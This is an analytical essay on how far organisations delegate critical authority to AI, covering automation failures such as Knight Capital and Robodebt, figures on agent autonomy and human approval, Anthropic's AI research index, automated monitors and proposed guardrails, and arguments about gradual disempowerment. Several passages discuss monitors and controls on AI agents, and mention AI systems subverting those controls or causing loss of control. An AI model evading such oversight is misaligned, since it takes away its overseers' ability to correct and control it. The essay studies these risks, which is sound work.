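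Relays do sometimes go wrong together. In November 1965, a relay in Ontario disconnected a healthy line because demand had outgrown a setting that engineers had chosen years earlier. The power shifted to neighbouring lines, whose relays disconnected them in turn, and some 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States lost electricity for up to 13 hours. Relays behaved similarly during the 2003 blackout, and regulators later set rules on how much load a relay must tolerate before it trips. Leaving an outdated setting in place is close to what ruined Knight, but the grid was working again the next day.

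Knight would have benefited from something like a relay. One of its trading groups already had software that automatically halted certain strategies when losses passed a limit, but SMARS had no such control. The SEC's rules required brokers to have controls that block orders beyond a preset amount of capital. A control like that takes the decision to stop trading away from people, and it would have saved the firm. So delegating more can make a system safer if the delegated power is narrow and only allows the system to stop something.

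This lesson carries over to AI only in part. Engineers can't test a language model on every kind of input it might meet, as they can with a relay, and many of the jobs companies want AI to do have no safe "off" position. Engineers can still put simple automatic limits around the model, such as the bank's $500 limit on each payment.

### How long people took to stop them

People eventually stopped or corrected all four systems, which counts against premise 4, that some accumulated steps can't be undone in time. The damage was also limited. Other brokers took over Knight's business, airlines had other aircraft, and the Australian government could simply stop sending notices. The deaths were irreversible, but society as a whole was never in danger.

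The time people took to respond to these failures varied widely. Knight's staff needed 45 minutes to stop the stray orders. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX less than five months after the first crash. The Australian government gave up income averaging about three years after the public criticism began, and subpostmasters waited roughly two decades for a court to rule that Horizon was unreliable. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the delay seems to have been longer when the errors looked like normal output, as false debts and shortfalls did, than when they were obvious, like millions of stray orders or a plane crash.

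People also defended the software. Ministers insisted in 2017 that Robodebt was working properly, and the Post Office kept defending Horizon's figures in court. Both had budgets, reputations and earlier decisions to protect. Horizon's figures were accepted as reliable evidence for twenty years, even though the software had no aims and did nothing to hide its errors.

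## How much authority AI systems hold today

Subpostmasters and their lawyers took about two decades to establish how much weight managers and courts had given Horizon. Nobody has done the same for the AI systems in use now. Surveys, download counts and the figures AI companies publish about themselves mostly count tools or tasks, not decisions.

The figures are easier to compare if we separate the systems into three groups. Some advise a person, who then acts. Some act after a person approves the action. Others act alone, and people look at the results later or not at all.

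| | Advises | Acts after approval | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Summarises a loan application | Prepares a payment that a clerk releases | Blocks a suspicious card payment |
| Infrastructure | Answers an engineer's question about the grid | Proposes a switching operation that an engineer confirms | Adjusts the cooling in a data centre |
| Armed forces | Sorts surveillance images | Proposes a target that an officer approves | Fires at an incoming missile |
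| AI development | Suggests a line of code | Writes a program that an engineer accepts | Carries out the small steps within a task |

### What agents can reach

Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Developers let agents use a calendar or a payment service by publishing a small program, called an MCP server, that provides tools for it. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), who works at AISI, collected 177,436 of these tools from 19,388 public servers. A language model sorted them by whether they let an agent read data, analyse it, or act on something external, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people checked samples and agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time.

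Tools that take actions made up 27 per cent of downloads in November 2024 and 65 per cent in February 2026. Among tools published by registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 per cent. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

Most of this activity is still in software development, which accounts for two-thirds of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. Stein found relatively few tools for high-stakes jobs outside finance, and these mostly supported the less sensitive parts of the work. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

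These figures are only a rough measure of operational access. A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not that an agent used it, and many downloads may come from developers who were only testing. Stein had download data for only about a fifth of the servers. The count also leaves out the private tools that companies build for themselves, where we would expect a bank's most sensitive connections to be. The method becomes less informative as agents switch to general-purpose tools, because an agent can use the same browser to look up train times or empty a bank account.

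### How closely people supervise agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, roughly the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026.

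People also check less as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have learned to watch the work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong, which could be better supervision than approving every step. They may also be giving the agent harder jobs that go wrong more often. People who found the agent unreliable probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the comparison exaggerates how much any one person's trust grows.

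When Claude Code asks for approval, users grant it 93 per cent of the time. This rate alone doesn't show whether they are rubber-stamping requests, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93 per cent if the other 7 per cent were bad. To find out, someone would have to insert requests that ought to be refused and count how many users approve, as researchers did with the radiologists.

Anthropic estimated that, for agents built by other companies, a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of tool calls, and 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible, or 8,000 in every million. Anthropic made these estimates with its own model and often could not see what happened outside its service, so people may have been more or less involved than it estimated.

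Other evidence suggests that people keep the larger decisions. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68 per cent of those deploying agents limited them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

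Agents are also less common in ordinary firms than one might expect from the download figures. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, reports Stanford's finding that agent deployment is still below 10% in most business functions. Firms that have adopted AI don't always let employees ignore it. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its business customers in 2026, and five had dismissed employees who refused to adopt AI, according to a Japanese summary on the news site HeadTopics. The sample is too small and selective to estimate how common such dismissals are, but these cases suggest that managers sometimes make the decision to delegate for users.

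### Finance

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, surveyed 118 firms in 2024 and found that three-quarters already used AI. The firms reported that 55 per cent of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The 55 per cent also included systems that made routine decisions themselves and referred critical or unclear cases to a person. The survey predates most of today's agents, but it is still useful because few official surveys distinguish levels of autonomy.

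The 2 per cent figure is easy to misread because the survey counted uses of AI, not decisions. Suppose a bank uses AI in 50 ways. In 49 of them, the AI helps staff make 1,000 decisions a day each. In the other, a program approves or blocks 5 million card payments a day without human review. That program is 2 per cent of the bank's uses of AI, but it accounts for 99 per cent of the decisions.

Banks and brokers let software act alone long before language models, as Knight Capital's router did, and they still do so mostly with narrow programs. Since 2024, general-purpose agents have also been able to get access to money. Stein counted 47 public MCP servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. He also noticed a trend towards tools that let agents pay in cryptocurrency, which makes mistakes harder to reverse. AISI developed this monitoring partly with the Bank of England,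 which suggests that supervisors consider the trend worth watching.

A count of servers doesn't show how much money agents move, who sets the limits, or how many payments a person confirms. Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions. That would be a much better measure of their authority, but nobody publishes the figure yet.

### Infrastructure

There is more official advice about AI in infrastructure than data on its use. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several allied countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for important decisions and to plan for the AI to fail, and warn that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. The guidance suggests that some operators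 are at least considering AI, but it does not show how many plants use it or follow the advice.

The best-documented cases of direct control involve specialised systems. In 2016 Google used a system from its AI company DeepMind to recommend settings for data-centre cooling, and human operators applied them. By 2018 Google was letting a successor change the settings itself. Every five minutes the successor takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible changes and chooses one that keeps within safety limits. The local control system checks the choice again. Operators can switch off the AI's control at any time, and ordinary automatic rules then take over. Google's move from advice to direct control in two years is what the delegation argument would predict, although Google kept the automatic rules as a fallback.

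In early 2022 a learning system from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran part of a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention. It adjusted valves to keep the product pure while the outside temperature changed. The plant's owner later adopted it permanently.

By the spring of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying passengers on more than 250,000 paid trips a week. The cars drive themselves but sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm what is around them. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled the traffic lights at many junctions at once. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 of these junctions, but they sent so many requests that staff couldn't answer promptly, and some cars stopped and blocked the road. Waymo suspended the service. Remote staff who can handle occasional requests may be unable to help when every vehicle sends one at the same time.

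Grid companies seem more cautious with language models. In 2025, for example, California's grid operator announced a trial of AI software that would read and analyse reports about power-plant outages. A system like that only advises, but companies have little reason to publicise control systems that attackers might study. The known cases therefore probably understate how much direct control AI systems have.

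### Armed forces

Armed forces have confirmed that they use AI to find targets, and they generally insist that people decide whether to strike. In 2024 an American official confirmed that computer vision had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools were helping his forces sort through data in the war with Iran, and that people would always decide what to shoot and when. The Defense Department has been in court over how it may use Claude, and a federal judge made her order against the government permanent in August, according to Mint Research (2026).

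A person can have the formal right to make a decision without examining it carefully. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army disputed this account, saying that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, the software had most of the real authority and they kept only formal authority, while under the army's account it only advised them.

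Some weapons act alone, within limits that people set in advance. Navies have used the Phalanx gun since about 1980. In automatic mode it detects and fires at incoming missiles, because a crew would be too slow, and people switch this mode on only in certain conditions. In Ukraine, some drones fly the last stretch to their target by themselves, so that they can still hit it after jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot has normally already chosen the target, such as a particular vehicle.

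There are no public statistics on how often officers reject AI-suggested targets, and the uses that armed forces choose to reveal may not be typical.

### Anthropic's index of AI development

AI development has the most detailed numbers of any field, though nearly all of the best ones come from a single company. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does. It uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it does the work with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", and can complete most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

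Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026, 1 per cent in March, 3 per cent in April, 12 per cent in May, 14 per cent in June, 22 per cent in July and 26 per cent in August. By August, AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of the work, and no part had reached level 5.

To produce these figures, Anthropic divided its research into several hundred kinds of task and had Claude rate each one every month from internal records, including Slack messages. Globaia reports that Claude's ratings matched those of staff exactly 59 per cent of the time and came within one level 97 per cent of the time. Two members of staff rating the same task matched exactly only 35 per cent of the time, so Claude does not seem to be a worse judge than the staff, but the levels themselves are vague. Agreement within one level is also not very reassuring, because the headline figure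 depends on telling level 3 from level 4. A rise from 1 to 26 per cent is probably too large to be noise, but the exact percentage is less certain.

Anthropic's incentives could also affect the figures. It sells Claude and has filed to list its shares, so a high figure is good advertising, but it also makes the company look riskier. Outsiders can't repeat the ratings because they can't read the records.

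### Tasks, actions and who approves them

By the index's definition a person supervises everything Claude does, but people see few of its individual actions. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or over a thousand a day for each running agent. An automatic monitor screened every action and blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in the month. A second monitor flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Anyone claiming that "a human is in the loop" therefore needs to specify whether they are counting finished tasks, for which Claude acts after approval, or individual actions, which it takes alone.

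People still make the decisions that set the direction of work at AI laboratories. Epoch AI's "Toward an O*NET for AI R&D" breaks down that work into tasks, and its companion list, as Globaia presents it, rates how much of each task AI typically handles. AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs, but it only helps people think when they choose what to work on, divide up computing power and decide what to release. Epoch calls these ratings best guesses, so they are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with Anthropic's finding that nothing has reached level 5.

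Other signs show more clearly that Anthropic depends on Claude in practice. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Since April, the company's monthly use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has been worth more than its wage bill, excluding payments in shares. Those prices overstate what the use costs Anthropic, but the comparison gives a sense of how much work staff would have to take back without Claude. Each engineer also contributes more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, far more than anyone could read at the old pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck.

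According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. This could mean that people are keeping control, or that they can't keep up with the agents' requests.

### Whether delegation has sped up AI progress

A company could hand over a quarter of its research to AI and progress no faster, for example if the AI did the easy quarter. Anthropic's assessment found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, had concluded in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of a staff survey, and said the argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

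METR's researchers then examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October. In their report of 5 November, as summarised by Globaia, they estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speedup. Their estimate is higher than Anthropic's mainly because they included newer models that the company had not released.

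METR's estimate is the best available, but it is uncertain. It applies to one company and to tasks with clear goals, and research with less clear goals may have sped up less. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster. METR concluded that the public had to rely on METR's judgment much more than was ideal.

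Even if the doubling is real, nobody knows whether it will continue. AI may have sped up Anthropic's progress only once, in which case progress in 2027 would equal about two years at the old rate. Or each improvement may speed up the next, in which case the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates four to five years of progress in 2027, with a real chance of more. METR's data fit both possibilities.

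### Why AI development is a special case

In finance, infrastructure and the armed forces, people can give a system more authority without changing what it can do. In AI development, people delegate the work of making the next model more capable, so the test of changing one factor at a time, which worked for the electricity company, does not work here. If an AI laboratory gives its agents more authority over research, it may get a better model a few months later, which would give it a reason to delegate more.

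Anthropic describes this loop as a commercial advantage. Its filing, quoted by Rai, says each version of Claude helps to build the next, "continuously accelerating our pace of development". Because of this loop, capability and delegation are no longer rival explanations of the danger. The rise in the index probably reflects better models, so greater capability led to more delegation. If METR is right about the speedup, that delegation has in turn made models more capable.

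The loop also increases the share of a project's time that human decisions take up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 20 choosing what to try and judging the results. If AI does the other 80 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, and people's work makes up 71 per cent of it. Making the AI infinitely fast would save only 8 more days, while handing it half of the people's work at its current speed would save 9. These numbers are invented, but any laboratory that speeds up everything except human judgment will be tempted to delegate that judgment too.

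Delegation in AI development can also weaken the checks on AI. According to Anthropic's filing, Claude increasingly generates training data and automates evaluations and safety audits. A mistake in the training data could give the next model a flaw that a faulty audit then misses, and that model may help to audit its successor. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic acknowledges that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

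AI can improve the checks as well. Programmers once wrote every instruction in a form close to what the machine executes, and later programming languages let them build much larger programs that still mostly did what they intended. AI tools for reviewing AI's work might do the same for researchers, depending partly on how much effort goes into the tools. Soni reports that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research in one week of July, and about 12 per cent of the part used by AI-driven research. The company calls these shares conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. One week is too short to tell whether safety's share is rising or falling.

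### What nobody measures

No published figure shows what share of consequential decisions AI systems make without approval in any of the four fields. No one regularly publishes how often people overrule these systems and whether they were right to.

Almost as little is known about dependence. Stein notes that some regulators monitor how far critical institutions rely on a few language models. But knowing that 40 banks use the same model, for example, doesn't show which of them could keep operating without it. The banks would have to switch the model off to find out, and regulators don't publish the results of any such test.

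For AI development, the main obstacle is access to information. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic's competitors have no equivalent of its index, so nobody can compare the companies on it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes metrics that every laboratory could report, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the budget goes to computing instead of people, and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. Laboratories already have most of the data for the first two, but the third is harder to measure because a company can count only the attempts it catches.

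## Whether useful AI can be kept away from critical authority

Anthropic could disconnect its agents and use Claude only to answer its researchers' questions. The researchers would then have to write code and run experiments themselves, while rival laboratories could still use agents for that work. Premise 3 of the delegation argument is that people hand over power in many steps, each attractive at the time. If the steps are attractive because of competition, a company may keep taking them even when its managers can see where they lead. Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by building AI that gives answers but never acts. Others think that law, cost and ordinary caution will restrain companies anyway.

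### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. A tool and an agent can both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then shows the user the result in an understandable form, whereas the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky expected that programmers could usually separate these two steps and leave out the second, since practically all software could already run as a tool.

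Karnofsky also considered the objection that people would build agents to outrun their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of safe AI either, so the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. He thereby conceded that a tool stays a tool only while its owners want it to. He also described how they might change their minds. If a tool needed more data, its programmers could let it skip particular steps of human review once it was clear that these steps worked as intended. A system administrator who commented on the original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, had seen the same pattern in his own job. He would write a program to answer a question, and once its answers were reliable, he would let it act with as little human input as possible.

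Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why tool AIs will lose out to agent AIs. The first is economic. Customers want a result, such as reaching their destination, and directions are only a substitute. A person who has to approve each action also becomes the slowest part of the process. If human approval takes up half the time a trading firm needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed.

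Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better, because a system that can choose which data to collect learns more from each example than one with a fixed set. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

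The second reason has little bearing on critical authority. Most of the actions Gwern lists, such as choosing training examples or adjusting a program's settings, don't give a system access to a power grid. A company could train a system through millions of simulated games and then use it only for advice. The economic argument is harder to avoid because it applies however the system learned.

In a discussion titled *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one commenter judged both sides "fairly wrong", since AI had become more general than the tool camp expected but was still "extremely non-agentic". Companies have since made agents a standard product. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says they do this because it makes business sense and users want it, much as Gwern predicted. It also claims that engineers can't keep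 AI docile just by wanting to, because systems become more like agents as they are trained to be more effective.

### Scientist AI

If that claim is right, a safe tool would need a different kind of training. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that a system can be dangerous in the ways that worry them only if it has all three parts of agency: intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and would only estimate probabilities.

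One part of the system, the world model, generates possible explanations of the available data and gives each a probability. A second part, the inference machine, uses these explanations to work out how likely an answer is:

Probability of the answer = sum over all explanations of (probability of the explanation × probability of the answer if that explanation is true)

Suppose an engineer asks whether a transformer with a high temperature reading will fail this week. There is a 70 per cent chance that the insulation is damaged, in which case the chance of failure is 10 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that the sensor is faulty, in which case it is 1 per cent. The system should answer 7.3 per cent, which weights both explanations by their probability. A less careful system might settle on one explanation and sound certain.

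The training would also teach a Scientist AI to distinguish "someone wrote that the transformer is safe" from "the transformer is safe". Ordinary language models learn by imitating what people write, and Bengio and colleagues worry that they absorb human goals and deceptions along with the facts. A Scientist AI would instead have to explain why people write what they do.

Even a system that only predicts might influence the world, for example if its forecast of a bank run caused one. Developers who rewarded it for accurate forecasts could inadvertently train it to make its forecasts come true. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched in 2025, describes its plan to prevent this by never rewarding the system during training for the real-world consequences of its answers. To do serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated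 way across many answers, and LawZero argues that nothing in the training encourages this.

The underlying paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), calls its arguments for accuracy and safety "semi-formal". They hold under stated conditions that a large system trained on messy data may not meet. LawZero is still developing the system. At its launch, Bengio said he wanted to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or laboratories would pay to train it at full scale, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Canada has since put 150 million Canadian dollars into the project and Germany has promised 100 million euros, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports in *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*.

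Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they would also use the Scientist AI as a guardrail. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and other software would block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent. Someone would also have to choose the threshold. Every blocked action costs a company money, so the same pressure that leads companies to remove human reviewers could lead them to raise the threshold.

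A Scientist AI would also be easy to turn into an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer and report the result. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool might recommend this, because a good plan makes full use of the owner's resources, and the AI is one of the most useful of them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could convert the system, and say that technical measures can't solve the problem without laws and international treaties.

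### Advice that people follow anyway

The driver in Karnofsky's example can see for herself whether the road ahead is blocked. But a commenter on his post observed that the most valuable advice from an advanced AI would be long, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them. The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model similarly keeps the right to overrule a well-informed adviser but gives up most of her real authority to him.

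Google Maps is also a good example for the other side. No city gave it authority over its roads, but so many drivers follow its directions that, as Gwern points out, it changes the traffic it is meant to describe and can make driving in an area much worse.

If a Scientist AI worked as intended, it would have no aims to advance with this kind of influence, which would remove the danger from misalignment. But a hospital that relied on it could still lose the ability to work without it. The AI could be wrong about many patients at once or go offline, and whoever controlled it could misuse it. An AI that only answers questions can therefore meet the definition of a critical system.

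### Why careful firms might lose

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues claim that companies that maintain strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage to those willing to hand substantial control to AI, and might not survive. The researchers expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, and to work at a scale that people can't follow closely.

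They also give two reasons why oversight becomes more expensive over time. Employing a person brings payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to software. And when companies expect AI to take over a task, they stop training people to do it, so there are fewer competent reviewers later.

Kulveit and colleagues argue this without data on firms that tried to keep oversight. Their claim can't be true of every firm, because checking is clearly worthwhile in some jobs. The following calculation shows where it stops being worthwhile.

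### When a firm drops human review

Without review, a firm's expected loss on each decision is the error rate times the loss per error. With review, it pays for the reviewer and still suffers the errors he misses. Review therefore pays if:

Cost of review per decision < error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to approve insurance claims. Reviewing a decision costs $2 and catches half of the errors, and each error costs the firm $10,000. If the system makes one error in 1,000 decisions, review is worth $5 a decision and the firm keeps it. If the firm then buys a better model that makes one error in 10,000, review is worth only $0.50 a decision and the firm drops it.

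Some of the harm may fall on other people, such as a patient who goes without treatment because the system wrongly refused her claim. If each error costs society $100,000, including the firm's share, the same review was still worth $5 to society when the firm dropped it.

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of a review | $2 | $2 |
| Value of the review to the firm | $5 | $0.50 |
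| Value of the review to society | $50 | $5 |

Review is worth doing for this firm until errors are rarer than one in 2,500, but for society it is worth doing until they are rarer than one in 25,000. Once the model improves enough that its error rate falls between those two thresholds, a sensible manager will remove a check that everyone else would want to keep.

The calculation also quantifies Kulveit and colleagues' claim. A firm that makes a million decisions a year and keeps reviewing them spends $2 million to save itself $500,000. A competitor that doesn't review its decisions can use the $1.5 million difference to lower its prices. The reviews prevent $5 million of harm, but most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for the reviews.

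However, the better model without review is still safer than the older one with it. Reviewers missed half of the older model's errors, so society lost an average of $50 per decision, compared with $10 now. Total harm can therefore fall even when oversight is removed. But it rises if the firm uses the cheaper process for more than five times as many decisions, and the average is a poor guide to the harm from a single day on which every decision is wrong.

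### Why the firm may get the sum wrong

Unlike our imaginary firm, a real one has to estimate its error rate, and rare errors take a long time to show up. To be 95 per cent confident that a system errs less than once in 10,000 decisions, a firm needs about 30,000 decisions in a row without an error. If its reviewers miss half of the errors, a clean record of that length is weaker evidence. Once the firm stops reviewing, it also loses its best source of information about whether the error rate has changed.

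Reviewers can also become less accurate. People who almost never find an error tend to look less carefully, and those who have never done the work themselves may not know what to look for. If reviewers caught only a fifth of the errors, each review would be worth $2 to society, exactly what it costs. If they caught fewer, human review would waste money even from society's point of view.

Cheaper checks are easier to justify. If the riskiest 5 per cent of decisions contain 80 per cent of the errors, reviewing only those costs an average of 10 cents a decision and is worth 40 cents to the firm. The formula shows why managers like the stage at which people handle only the exceptions. But reviewing only exceptions works only if the firm can tell in advance which decisions are risky, and the errors that ruined Knight Capital came from orders that looked routine. A software check that costs one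 cent a decision pays for itself if it catches more than 1 per cent of errors. A firm that has dropped human review might therefore still buy a guardrail like LawZero's, if running a model as capable as the agent is cheap enough.

### What holds firms back

Liability can make human review worth paying for. If courts made the insurer pay the full $100,000 for each error, review would be worth $5 to it and it would rehire the reviewers. Any payment over $40,000 per error would be enough. But liability works only if the victim can prove what went wrong and the firm can pay. Britain's subpostmasters needed about two decades to prove their case. A company worth $50 million has no more to lose from a billion-dollar disaster than from a $50 million one.

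Narayanan and Kapoor think that such restraints are already strong where errors have serious consequences. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI is entering a highly regulated world, and that the real bottlenecks in many workflows are legal or organisational. Gwern expects firms to remove human steps because they are slow, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that firms often aren't allowed to. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. However, they give little evidence that regulation also holds back changes that managers badly want, and old technology has its own dangers.

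Gwern concedes part of this, accepting that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". The two views may describe different periods, since restraints can hold for twenty years while they become harder to maintain, and then give way.

Unreliability also holds firms back, and some customers pay for caution. At one error in 1,000, the insurer kept its reviewers though no regulator required them, and at one in 100, review would have been worth $50 a decision to it. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year, while its rival Waymo kept its permits and grew. Being less careful didn't help Cruise,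 because the accident was visible and a regulator could take away its permission to operate. An insurer that wrongly refuses one claim in 10,000 is much less likely to be noticed or to lose its permission to operate.

### What two opposed camps agree on

In April 2025, one group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and transforms the world within a few years. Two weeks later, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both groups agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems. They list data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making as extreme cases.

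They also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029, so they think it may remain unfit for jobs that require very high assurance. Before AI matches top experts at virtually everything, they expect each industry to hand over tasks slowly, as it becomes convinced that the systems are reliable.

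Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about what happens later. In a footnote, *AI 2027* suggests that handing important responsibilities to AI may make sense once people have rigorously shown that the AI is aligned or adequately controlled, though it says nobody is close to showing this. It also predicts that controls that don't depend on alignment will fail against much more capable systems, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in such controls.

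The agreement is useful because it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, which is what the two groups mostly argue about. But it only covers what people should do, and the essay doesn't explain who would stop a company when it calculates that delegating control is to its advantage. The essay also leaves "autonomous control" and "critical systems" undefined, so it is unclear whether they cover Google's AI, which has adjusted the cooling of data centres since 2018. Operators can switch that system off at any time, so the authors might well accept it, but a rule would have to permit such systems explicitly.

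### Which fields can hold out

People are most likely to keep making a decision themselves instead of delegating it to AI when human review takes little time or money compared with the possible loss, when they would bear most of that loss, and when no rival gains by being faster.

Planned switching on a power grid meets these conditions fairly well. Grid companies are mostly regulated monopolies, so a competitor can't take their customers by sacking its own engineers, and a planned operation can usually wait a few minutes for approval. Air traffic control is similar. But a lack of competition isn't enough by itself. The Australian department behind Robodebt had no competitor but still removed its officers, because it wanted the savings and the people it harmed had little power to hold it accountable.

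Doctors can probably keep control of treatment decisions, since they risk lawsuits and their licences. They will find it harder to keep control of high-volume work such as reading scans, where a hospital short of specialists has much to gain from skipping human review. Human control over launching nuclear weapons should be easier to keep than either, because a state almost never makes that decision and would suffer terribly from a mistake. The pressure to delegate it comes from having only a few minutes between a warning and an impact. A state can relieve that pressure by keeping some weapons on submarines that would survive an attack.

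Finance has already handed most decisions that take less than a second to automated systems, and human reviewers are too slow to take them back. Banks can still limit how much a system may spend before it stops. Armed forces are under more pressure to delegate, because delay does more harm in war than in any market, and civilians harmed by a wrong strike can seldom claim compensation from the army responsible. Officers will probably keep the formal right to approve targets, but they will have less and less time to use it.

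AI development looks like the field least able to keep AI away from critical authority, because laboratories are in a close race, outsiders would bear most of the loss from a disaster, and human judgment takes up a growing share of the time each project needs. However, only a few companies would have to agree to slow down. Bengio and colleagues think that global coordination is the only way out of such a race. Each laboratory would then need to know that the others were keeping to the agreement, but only Anthropic currently publishes an index of how much of its research is led by AI.

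## When delegation can no longer be reversed

A bank or laboratory that has delegated too much under pressure from competitors can still reverse the decision if it can do the work another way. Premise 4 of the delegation argument is that people cannot undo some of the accumulated steps in time. The words "in time" matter because almost any organisation could learn to do without a piece of software given ten years.

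### A test for recoverability

People can recover from a system's failure if they act before the damage becomes permanent:

Time to notice + time to decide + time to restore the function < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule patients' medicines. Its staff need 4 hours to switch back to paper charts, and patients start to suffer permanent harm after 12 hours without a working schedule. The hospital therefore has 8 hours to notice a failure and decide what to do. If the system crashes, nurses will notice within minutes.

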